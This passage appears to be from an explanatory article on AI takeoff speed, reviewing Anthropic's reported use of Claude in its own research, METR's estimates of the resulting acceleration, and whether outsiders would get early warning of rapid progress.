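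Four months is a short period for measuring a trend, and staff may give better systems harder work. But Naam's evidence is relevant to takeoff in a way that a test score isn't, because AI research consists of real tasks. If systems improve quickly at the tidy parts and slowly at the messy ones, the messy parts will determine how fast the research goes.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

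AI can shorten the rounds only if it helps make better AI. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading.

If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The actual speedup could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead. But if people always had to do a fifth of the work at their old speed, no AI, however capable, could make research more than five times as fast. Anthropic said in September that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace.

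METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between 12 August and 29 October, and published its findings on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models on an index combining many tests had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the speedup.

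Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but called this number very uncertain. If 80% of the extra speed came from AI, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. This is less than a doubling, so METR's result doesn't necessarily contradict what Anthropic said in September.

Anthropic's employees gave much higher numbers, estimating in informal polls that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered without much thought and because speeding up employees doesn't speed up the whole company as much. For example, a programmer who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for a training run.

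METR's own estimate has weaknesses too. METR estimates that the speed-up is roughly twofold but says it could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Infobae notes that the estimate might be too high because the index measures tasks that are easy to check and because progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful before the public version was released, so outsiders can't check much of the basis for the estimate.

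Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts by saying the details might help other developers go faster. In his reply, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself, but that the pace could increase further.

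Other evidence suggests that AI working alone was still a weak researcher earlier in the year. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the training time in 82 steps from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement took people about 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500.

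METR gave six AI models the record from March 2026 and let each spend up to $10,000 on improving it. People might have improved the record by about 4% for that money. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, improved it by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%, while the apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise. Newer models might do better. The models in the experiment worked by themselves, whereas Anthropic's researchers mostly use models as assistants.

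### One faster year

If one round is as much progress as Anthropic used to make in two years, a doubling of pace means that a round now takes about one year, so q for this step is about 0.5. If q stayed at 0.5, the next round would take six months and the one after that three months. All the rounds of the takeoff after the current one would take one year in total.

But we can't tell from a single step whether q will stay the same. If AI assistants have given research a one-off boost, as Hanson would expect, q will go back to 1 and each later round will take another year. Even if q does stay the same, the answer depends heavily on its value. The later rounds would take about five years in total if the speed-up is 1.3 times (q = 0.77), but about four months if it is 3 times (q = 0.33).

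The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, favours a faster takeoff. He says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI) less than a year away, though the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit a bottleneck. He points out that Anthropic's estimate of the speed-up in AI R&D had risen to about 1.7 times, from at least 1.5 only six weeks earlier. Ryan Greenblatt, who had replied to Patel about learning on the job, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

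The rise from 1.5 to 1.9 is weaker evidence of acceleration than it looks, because METR included new, unreleased Anthropic models, so the estimates don't cover the same systems. METR said it had seen no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data to further progress over the next 12 months, but according to Infobae, it had little confidence in this conclusion and changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times.

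Today's AI systems seem to have sped up the work of one leading developer by something like 70%, even though they still lack judgement and can't do everything a human researcher can. This is a problem for the childhood argument, which is that an AI weaker than people can't contribute much to its own improvement, so development will stay at a human pace until it grows up. Today's systems can contribute this much because their abilities are uneven. Unlike a child, an AI can write most of a company's code before it can plan the company's research.

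### Would people see it coming?

In his Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik argues that people will have plenty of warning because weak systems will come first. He expects companies to sell half-finished general AI because it will be useful, so society will go through many upheavals before AI reaches human level. He also expects people to have nearly human-level AI to help them respond. He compares imagining a human-level AI in today's world to imagining a Tyrannosaurus rex in a modern city.

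He has been largely right so far. Millions of people used weak language models for years before the models could do a day's work. Byrnes's brain-like learner could still be an exception, since few people would pay attention to it while it was weak.

But the public saw Anthropic's acceleration late and incompletely. The Indian Express reports that three of the systems behind it were ones Anthropic had trained between July and October but not released. thezvi says that someone who looked only at released models could argue that the pace had not changed except for one jump in the spring. Although a weak start gives everyone early warning, a later acceleration inside a company may at first be visible only to its employees.

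For this reason, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, want AI companies to measure, in a form they could share, how much AI is speeding up their research. They consider this speedup the most relevant early sign of rapid gains. They expect companies to be reluctant to publish such numbers on their own, because competitors and regulators would see them.

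They also suggest that governments should reconsider any plan that assumes slow progress if AI completes software projects of several weeks by itself or substantially automates more than half of AI research. By November 2026, the reported figures were about a week for software projects and about a quarter for AI research, although the second figure is Anthropic's measure of the work Claude leads, which isn't quite the same thing.

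A warning slows a takeoff only if people act on it. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down, while the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, according to The Indian Express, but Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia and President Trump disagreed.
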